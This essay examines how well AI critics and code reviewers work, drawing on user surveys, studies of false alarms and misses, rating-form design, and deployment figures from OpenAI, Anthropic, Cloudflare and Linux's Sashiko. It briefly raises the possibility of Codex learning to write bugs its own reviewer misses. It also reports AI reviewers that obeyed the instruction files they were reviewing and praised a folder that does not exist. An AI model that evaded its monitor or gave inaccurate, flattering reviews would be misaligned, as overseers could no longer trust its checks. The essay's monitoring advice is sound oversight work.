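A difference of 0.67 would result if two in three people moved up one step, for example from "neutral" to "agree", and a difference of 0.11 if only one in nine did. All the differences were statistically significant, but with thousands of responses even a small difference can be significant.

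Length alone could produce this whole pattern, and some people wrote that the AI reviews were too long. So the survey can't show how much of the difference came from better comments rather than more comments.

Overall, 53.9% of people found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't, while 61.5% expected such reviews to be useful in future. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

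Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. This shows that people can praise a critique that didn't change their minds. Such a review can still be useful, since it can confirm what a reader already thought.

A model sorted the 320 usable written comments into themes. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance. Nitpicking and excessive length were also among the five most common complaints. One author, who was otherwise impressed, wrote that the review leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". The most common praise was that the reviews turned criticisms into specific revisions.

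### What the survey can't settle

Answering was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about AI reviews may have been more likely to respond. The mix of respondents also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though nobody preferred either kind.

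Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group, which avoids this problem. Both groups preferred the AI reviews, authors more strongly than committee members. Authors' preference may have been stronger because their human reviews came with scores, and sometimes a recommendation to reject, while the AI review had neither. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first round received the questionnaire along with the decision.

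The labels may have affected the ratings too. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated how logical comments were, and some of the comments contained fallacies. They rated fallacious comments 1.47 points lower than sound ones when the comments had no label, 1.28 points lower when they were labeled as written by AI, and only 0.42 points lower when they were labeled as written by a human. If the same thing happened at AAAI-26, readers were too lenient with the human reviews, and the ratings understated the AI's advantage. But reviewers reading papers in their own field may be less easily swayed by labels than people judging short comments.

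Readers who agreed that a review "accurately identified technical errors" were giving an opinion, not counting errors. The system missed 36% of the planted errors in SPECS, and a reader at the conference had no way to notice misses like those. Biswas and colleagues did count one narrow kind of mistake. They checked the 1,356 references in 100 of the AI reviews and found a single error, a paper attributed to the wrong venue. That is much stronger evidence about invented references than any rating, though it doesn't cover the reviews' claims about the papers themselves.

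### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Ratings also don't show how a critic's mistakes change the way people use it. Researchers have measured this effect in warning systems for decades, and they distinguish two responses, compliance and reliance. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds and reliance as the tendency not to act when none does. For a critic, compliance means acting on its comments, and reliance means not searching for flaws where it made no comment.

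In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007). The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and they had to press a key.

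Some students worked without help, and the others had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. Another announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, for 100% recall and 56% precision. A third never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures, for 100% precision and 20% recall. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

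| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to respond after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Correct alarms accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms accepted | – | – | 35% | – |
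| Correct silences accepted | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Misses accepted | – | – | – | 5% |

Students whose aid raised false alarms still accepted 93% of its correct alarms, but they took about four times as long to do so as students with the perfect aid, evidently because they checked the gauge each time. They also believed about a third of the false alarms and detected failures less well than students with no aid.

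The false alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they controlled the ball worse during silent periods than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. The misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its rare alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid.

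Each group had only about eight students. The aid with false alarms spoke 72 times while the other spoke 8 times, so some of the harm may have come from the interruptions. A critic's comment can also be easier to check than a spoken alarm because it gives a location and a reason.

Later studies disagree on whether false alarms or misses are worse. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people trusted a target-spotting system equally whether its false alarm rate was high or low, when overall reliability was the same. Telling them the rate raised their trust. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* supports Dixon and colleagues' finding about compliance, since drivers used warnings less when some were false. But it also cites driving studies in which false alarms made no difference, and one in which they helped. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty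 Information on Pharmacists' Trust* summarizes the literature as showing the opposite, that false alarms usually reduce trust less than misses.

Some of this disagreement probably reflects how much harm each kind of mistake does. A pharmacist loses a few seconds to a false alarm, but a miss could give a patient the wrong pill. The studies also differ in whether they measure people's opinion of a tool (trust) or what they do with its advice (compliance). *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which tested automated advice, found a correlation of 0.45 between the two, so differences in trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in compliance. A team that wants to know whether false alarms are driving people away from its critic should look at what people do with its comments as well as ask how much they trust it.

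### How developers used an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) shows both responses in an experiment where 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted quality problems. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a review by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. Today's AI critics would find more of the problems, but the developers' behaviour is still informative.

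Developers kept an average of 89% of ChatGPT's comments in their final reviews, or about 81% when calculated from the average numbers of comments. Many of these comments were minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, independent developers rated the planted problems 2.2 on average and ChatGPT's other comments 1.6.

Developers also relied heavily on ChatGPT's reviews, and this did more damage. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems, and ChatGPT's reviews named 42% on average. If developers given the reviews had searched as usual and added ChatGPT's findings to their own, they should have reached roughly 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58), assuming the two sets of findings were independent. Instead, they found a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. They concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had commented on, found few of the problems it had missed, and didn't save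 time.

Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own. The same advice applies when testing an AI critic, because a rater who reads the critique first will probably notice fewer of the flaws it missed.

### How often people reject wrong feedback

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often experts reject an AI's mistakes. Twelve people with teaching experience each scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They had told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had changed any of its scores.

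After the researchers discarded changes that an expert couldn't fairly be expected to catch, 26 wrong judgments remained.

| The AI's judgment | Share of ratings that rejected it |
|---|---|
| Wrong (26 judgments) | 44% |
| Too generous (9 of the 26) | 51% |
| Too harsh (17 of the 26) | 40% |
| Correct (80 judgments) | 10% |

The experts accepted most of the wrong judgments, even though they had watched the videos and formed their own opinions first. They did better on larger errors, rejecting 55% of judgments that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. In signal detection terms, they were moderately good at telling right judgments from wrong ones (d′ of about 1.1) and reluctant to reject any (criterion of about +0.7).

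At these rates, if one judgment in twenty were wrong, only about one rejection in five would be justified, because there would be far more correct judgments to reject by mistake. A team that deleted every comment a single reader disagreed with could lose many good ones.

The experts also rejected overly harsh judgments less often than overly generous ones. This is worrying when the judge is an AI critic, because an overly harsh judgment is closer to a hallucinated problem. But the difference is based on only 17 and 9 judgments, and students may show the opposite pattern. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research by Li and colleagues in which students found it harder to detect feedback that wrongly called their answer correct. Students who gave a wrong answer presumably believed it, so they had little reason to question feedback that agreed with them.

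People who know less about the subject have more trouble judging feedback. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), programming students struggled to tell whether ChatGPT's feedback was right unless both the feedback and the code were simple. Some believed feedback about problems that didn't exist. Others distrusted feedback because it didn't include code, though that has little to do with whether it was correct.

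Expertise in a neighbouring subject may not be enough to judge a critique. A video in *EduPanel* said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the division that makes eggs and sperm. The AI pointed out that they copy it before that stage. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If these experts had been rating a critic that missed the error, they would not have marked it down.

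An apparent mistake by an AI can also affect how people treat its next piece of advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people estimated probabilities and then saw an AI's recommendation. Sometimes a person was nearly certain and barely changed their estimate when the AI disagreed. On the task after that, people changed their estimates in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. This is only suggestive, because people who are often nearly certain may change their estimates less anyway, and the AI may have been right.

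### Wording a rating form

A form can avoid many of these problems if each item covers only one thing. For example, the statement that a review "overemphasized minor issues" combines two complaints. A reader might agree because the critic raised trivial points, or because it called them serious. The form below separates them.

| When | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critique appears | What problems do you see in this work? | A list |
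| For each comment | Does this problem exist? | Yes / No / I can't tell |
| If it exists | How much does it matter? | Must fix / Worth fixing / Not worth mentioning |
| If it exists | How serious does the comment make it sound? | Too serious / About right / Not serious enough |
| If it is worth fixing | Does the comment give enough evidence to check it? | Yes / No |
| With a known flaw on the screen | Which comment, if any, identifies this flaw? | A comment's number / None |
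| Afterwards | What did you do about each comment? | Changed the work / Checked it and changed nothing / Ignored it |

If a rater answers "No" when asked whether the problem in a comment exists, the comment counts as a hallucinated problem. If the rater answers "Not worth mentioning", it counts as a nitpick. Since raters label every comment, the tester can calculate the share of bad comments and their number per critique. On the shop's averaging function, the comment "`total` would be clearer as `total_price`" would get "Yes" and then "Not worth mentioning". The comment "the loop runs past the end" would get "No", and the rater would need to answer no further questions about it.

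The 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a similar sequence on 2,960 comments. They judged whether each comment was correct, then how significant it was, and finally whether it had enough evidence. 60.0% of GPT-5.2's comments passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect comments than the best-rated human, which a single overall mark would have hidden. The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, because they were limited to five comments per paper and could choose their best, while the average human review had 8.8.

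This kind of rating is slow. The scientists spent 469 hours on it, or about nine and a half minutes per comment. A team with less time could rate a random sample of comments instead of asking for quick impressions of all of them.

The CriticGPT study found that showing raters a known flaw makes their answers more consistent. But raters should see it only after they have listed the problems they notice and judged the comments. Otherwise they may stop looking for other problems or dismiss every comment about anything else. Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote the critique reduces the influence of its source on their ratings.

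A tester can also slip a few comments that are known to be false, and a few known to be true, into the critiques, to see how often raters reject each kind. Suppose raters let 90% of true comments and 56% of false ones stand, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with the AI's judgments. If they let 80% of a critic's comments stand, then

true share = (0.80 − 0.56) / (0.90 − 0.56) = 71%

The critic's precision, with nitpicks counted as real, would be about 71% instead of 80%. This estimate assumes that the planted comments are about as hard to judge as the critic's own, and it is unreliable if raters reject the two kinds at similar rates.

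The last question on the form is needed because people don't always act on their opinions. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers for another conference, ICLR 2025, who had received AI suggestions for improving their reviews. They asked separately whether the suggestions were relevant, whether any were inappropriate, and whether the reviewer had considered revising and had made edits. In *EduPanel*, experts revised their own score in only 21% of cases where the AI's was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right, so the revisions alone would have shown little of what the experts had noticed.

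Where possible, the tester should also check whether the work improved. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) followed 215 students through 6,693 submissions. Written hints were associated with higher completion rates and fewer attempts. AI-written test cases, which are meant to show a student an input that makes the program fail, had little overall effect, and only 66% of them were valid. Even the valid ones didn't reduce the number of further attempts, perhaps because beginners didn't know how to find the bug from a failing example.

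## Watching a critic in everyday use

Once a team puts a critic to work, the team no longer has a list of the code's flaws to check the critic's comments against. Few developers will fill in a form about each comment, so the team has only a log of what the critic wrote and what people did next.

| What the log records | Why it can look too good | Why it can look too bad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that get a comment | The critic nitpicks | Most of the changes are sound |
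| Share of comments followed by a code change | People or coding agents apply suggestions without checking them | Developers postpone a fix or make it in a later change |
| Share of ratings that are positive | Only people who liked a comment bother to rate it | Only annoyed people bother |
| Share of comments marked wrong | Most people ignore a bad comment without marking it | Some people mark a true comment wrong because it is a nuisance |
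| How often people override the critic | The critic rarely blocks anything | People override it in an emergency |

None of these signals counts missed flaws.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own critics

Trębacz and colleagues published figures for OpenAI's Codex reviewer in December 2025. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. More than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive.

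A code change after a comment is better evidence than a rating because it takes some effort. But authors often made these changes with Codex's help, and a coding agent may act on a false alarm as readily as on a real flaw.

OpenAI compares the reviewer's results on Codex's code and on people's code as an indirect check on whether Codex is learning to get past its own reviewer. The team considers the results similar so far but acknowledges that the two kinds of code may differ. The 46% and 53% figures can't answer this question because they cover only flaws the reviewer commented on. If Codex learned to write bugs that its reviewer can't detect, the reviewer would make fewer comments, but authors might act on the same share of them.

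Anthropic released its own code reviewer in March 2026, after using it internally for months. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings incorrect. Anthropic doesn't define "substantive", so extra trivial comments could also have raised the share. The 16% may have been unusually low, since code output per engineer had tripled within a year and reviewers were struggling to keep up.

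Anthropic also gives figures by size of change. The last column below divides the average number of findings by the share of changes that had any.

| Size of the change | Changes with findings | Average findings per change | Average when there were any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 | 8.9 |

Large changes get far more findings in total but fewer per line. Small changes average at least 10 findings per 1,000 lines, and large ones at most 7.5. The reviewer may be missing more in large changes, or large changes may contain more routine code.

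GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that its AI reviewer gives actionable feedback in 71% of reviews and leaves no comments in the other 29%. Yang and colleagues cite this as 71% of the reviewer's comments being actionable, but the figure is a share of reviews, not comments. A critic that made one useful comment and nine useless ones in every review would still give actionable feedback in 100% of reviews.

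### Why benchmarks give much lower figures

In the OpenCodeReview comparison, precision ranged from 7% to 38%, much lower than an error rate below 1% would seem to imply. Some of the gap arises because the comparison tested Claude Code's review command, while Anthropic's figures describe a service in which several agents look for bugs and others check what they find. But the same critic can also have both low precision and an error rate below 1%, depending on how each is measured.

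Suppose a critic makes 1,000 comments in a month. Of these, 200 point out flaws that a benchmark's answer key would list, 300 point out other real flaws, 300 are nitpicks and 200 report hallucinated problems. Developers change the code after 460. They rate only 50, giving 41 a thumbs up and 9 a thumbs down.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on a benchmark that counts every unlisted comment as false | 200/1,000 | 20% |
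| Precision, nitpicks counted as noise | 500/1,000 | 50% |
| Precision, nitpicks counted as real | 800/1,000 | 80% |
| Comments followed by a code change | 460/1,000 | 46% |
| Ratings that were positive | 41/50 | 82% |
| Comments marked wrong | 9/1,000 | 0.9% |

In the log, a comment counts as right unless somebody objects, whereas on the benchmark only comments that match the key count as right. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says what share of comments people rated. Flaws in the code that nobody noticed would not change any of the six results, however many there were.

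When a developer rejects a critic's comment, the rejection may reveal little about what was wrong with it. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic counts the clicks after the change is merged. A thumbs down can mean that the comment was wrong or was noise, so the count mixes hallucinated problems with nitpicks. A developer can also dismiss a comment without rating it or giving a reason.

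A team could instead count every comment that nobody acts on as false. By that rule, the Codex reviewer's precision on Codex's own code would be 46%, even though over 80% of the reactions were positive. The rule wrongly counts true comments that a developer chose to leave for later as false, but it also counts the noise that people silently ignore.

There is good evidence that benchmarks undercount real flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models searched for 21 known bugs in older versions of open-source programs. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing it. Across all the runs, the models also found 316 distinct bugs that weren't on the list. If only the listed bugs had counted as correct, precision could not have exceeded 6% (21/337), even if every reported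 bug was real. A model checked the extra bugs, which is weak confirmation, but 189 of them had already been fixed or were known to the programs' maintainers.

People who receive an AI's reports can also be much less satisfied with them than its developer is. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the security holes found through Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models, are genuine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the project's public register had 7,349 entries in November 2026, of which 5,276 were real and unique, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Duplicates describe real flaws, but somebody still has to read them. The share of correct entries is 94% if duplicates count as correct and 72% if only unique findings do.

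Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received through the project. He concluded that 19 (56%) didn't describe security holes. Curl is only one program, and some of the 19 may still have been ordinary bugs. Anthropic has also sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, so the reports to curl may not have passed the checks behind the 94.2%.

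### A month of reviews at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, whose large network delivers and protects websites, built its own critic. Its engineers first gave a model the changed lines of code and asked it to find bugs. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the model hallucinated syntax errors and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it.

The current system uses up to seven specialised reviewers, for subjects such as security and documentation. Their instructions also list what to leave out. The security reviewer, for example, must not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A coordinating model then merges duplicates and drops nitpicks and objections it considers false, reading the source code when it isn't sure.

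Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes and reported 159,103 findings. Cloudflare describes the average of 1.2 findings per review as deliberately low. But the system reviews a change again whenever its author updates it, so the average per change is 3.3. Later reviews leave out problems the author has fixed, which lowers the average per review. These reviews also repeat problems that remain, so the total may count some more than once.

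Cloudflare breaks down 145,207 of the findings by reviewer and severity. About 5% were critical, 40% were warnings and 55% were suggestions. Cloudflare says the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but its table lists 8.6% for the code quality reviewer. The critics assigned these labels themselves, so the table can't show whether the code quality reviewer found more serious bugs or overstated severity more often.

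Engineers can force an approval by writing "break glass", and they did this for 288 changes, or 0.6%. Cloudflare is prouder of this figure than of any other, but it is weak evidence about false alarms because the system is biased towards approval and blocks a change only for a critical problem or a risk to a live service. If the system had blocked 5% of changes, or about 2,400, 288 overrides would equal 12% of the blocked changes. Engineers may also override the system to release an urgent fix, whether or not its objections are right.

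Cloudflare acknowledges that the critic often lacks information about why a system has a particular design, can't confirm that other programs still work after a change, and misses bugs that depend on precise timing. But Cloudflare doesn't publish a rate for missed flaws or false alarms.

### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, send proposed changes to public mailing lists. Sashiko, an AI reviewer built by Google engineers, can read those lists and review the changes using kernel-specific instructions, according to the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*. Two of those engineers, Gushchin and Brewer (2026), argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that reviewing code has always limited large open-source projects more than writing it has.

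Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs that human reviewers had missed, and reported that it found 53% of them, according to *Tekoäly tarkistaa nyt Linux-ytimen koodia*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN. This is strong evidence that Sashiko can add to human review, but it doesn't show that Sashiko is the better reviewer. Human reviewers score 0% on this set only because Gushchin chose bugs they had missed, and the result doesn't show how well Sashiko finds the bugs they do catch.

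The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Sashiko's developers give a preliminary estimate of under 20% for these, and say many of the cases are open to interpretation. If, for example, 18 of 100 comments were counted as false but 12 of the 18 were debatable, precision could be anywhere from 82% to 94%.

Sashiko also set off a dispute among kernel developers in July 2026. Ferreira reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (2026) that Torvalds, who created Linux, defended AI as a tool and "clearly a useful one". His support may persuade more people to use such tools, but it doesn't measure what they miss.

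### A critic that praised the mistake

Instruction files for coding agents are hard for a critic to review because there is usually no test to run. When Yang and colleagues tested three tools on 446 past changes to such files, OpenCode found 3.9% of the 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%.

Pooling all three reviews would have recovered only 6.9% of the concerns people raised. On 78% of the changes, none of the tools raised any concern that a person had raised. The tools caught none of the 38 concerns about invented content, such as a reference to a file that doesn't exist, and only one of the 146 about instructions too trivial to include.

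Authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one caught, so the tools weren't just leaving out nitpicks. But each tool reviewed each change only once, and the results measure agreement with human reviewers, not overall usefulness. The researchers also cite a test on ordinary code in which single tools reached 20% to 32% recall.

Some of the tools' comments were worse than no comment. One file described a folder that didn't exist. A human reviewer had objected, but OpenCode listed the folder structure among the file's strengths and called it "correct". In another case, the author had decided to support only Python 3.12 and to ignore graphics processors for now, but Codex recommended the opposite on both points.

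A third example is less convincing. A human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the latest version with long-term support, but Codex and Claude Code both said it was Java 25. Yang and colleagues say the tools made this up, but Java 25 did come out with long-term support in September 2025. The tools may have applied newer facts to an older change.

One possible cause of these failures is that coding agents normally load and follow a project's instruction file. The researchers found that some reviewers obeyed the rules they were supposed to check.

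The study also looked at AI reviews that projects received in ordinary use. In 139 cases, both a person and an AI had reviewed an instruction file written by AI. In 109 of them (78%), the person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI missed. About 40% of AI comments on instruction files only summarised the change. A log that counted those comments as reviews would make the files look much better checked than they were.

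### A monitoring routine

A team can measure most of what the log leaves out with four regular checks.

A team should label a random sample of comments, including comments that nobody rated or acted on. The labellers shouldn't know how the author responded. They can use the questions from the rating form to separate real flaws, nitpicks and hallucinated problems. If 70 of 100 comments report real flaws, the 95% interval for precision is roughly 61% to 79%. At five minutes each, labelling 100 comments takes a little over eight hours. At Cloudflare's rates, a sample of 100 would contain only about five critical findings, so the team should sample those separately. It should also sample any comments that a filter deleted.

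The team can test the critic by planting known flaws in copies of real changes, kept well away from the code the team releases. The test should include some clean changes too. Repeating the same test every month, and whenever the critic's model or instructions change, shows whether recall is slipping. Regular testing matters because the model can change without most developers noticing. For example, Cloudflare's system can automatically switch to an older model when the current one is overloaded.

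If a critic catches 26 of 50 planted flaws after earlier catching 30, the drop could easily be chance, so the team should repeat the test before drawing conclusions. The team should also avoid famous old bugs, which a model may recall without seeing the code. Help Net Security reports that when Anthropic asked its models about the 21 bugs in its test without showing them any code, its newest models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed later.

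When someone fixes a bug, the team can use a method such as SZZ to find the change that introduced it, then look up the critic's review of that change.

| What the critic did | What the team learns |
|---|---|
| It didn't run, or the review failed | The critic doesn't cover all the code |
| It made no comment | The critic missed the flaw |
| It commented only on other things | The critic missed the flaw and may have drawn attention away from it |
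| It reported the bug, but nobody fixed it | The comment was unclear, or people had stopped trusting the critic |

These cases also give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose that over three months developers fix 60 bugs because of the critic's comments, and another 40 are discovered after release. If the critic had reported 10 of those 40, it found 70 of the 100 known bugs. Its true recall is probably lower, since some bugs haven't been discovered yet and this count leaves out any that only human reviewers caught.

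OpenAI says fewer of its code changes now need a later bug fix. That is the right kind of outcome to watch, but Trębacz and colleagues give no numbers, and the drop could also come from coding models writing better code.

The team should track **comments per change** separately for each severity level and size of change. At Anthropic's averages, a team would see 4.0 findings per change if half its changes were small and half were large, but 6.1 if four in five were large, even with no change in the critic's behavior. Anthropic's reviewer gives its counts by severity in a machine-readable form, which makes this easy to automate.

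The number of comments per change is most useful alongside the other checks. If it rises and the critic catches no more planted flaws, the extra comments are probably noise. If it falls and the critic catches just as many planted flaws, the critic has probably improved. If both fall, the critic may just be raising fewer objections overall, valid or not.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose 100 of a team's 1,000 changes contain a serious bug. The critic reports 60 of those bugs, makes no comment on the other 40 buggy changes, and comments on 180 of the 900 sound changes. Of the 760 changes without a comment, 40, or 5.3%, have a serious bug. A clean review therefore roughly halves the risk from 10%. If the critic had found only 4 of the 100 bugs, about the rate of the best tool on instruction files, a clean review would not lower the risk.

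A critic may also raise no objection because no review took place. Anthropic's reviewer never blocks a change by itself, and a review that fails or runs out of time gets the same "neutral" status as one that finishes. A program that checks only the status can't distinguish the two, though a person can by opening the report.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Suppose that the critic catches 60 of the 100 bugs, as before, and that human reviewers would catch 50. If they miss bugs independently, 20 get past both, but 40 get through if people stop reviewing the changes that the critic passes without comment.
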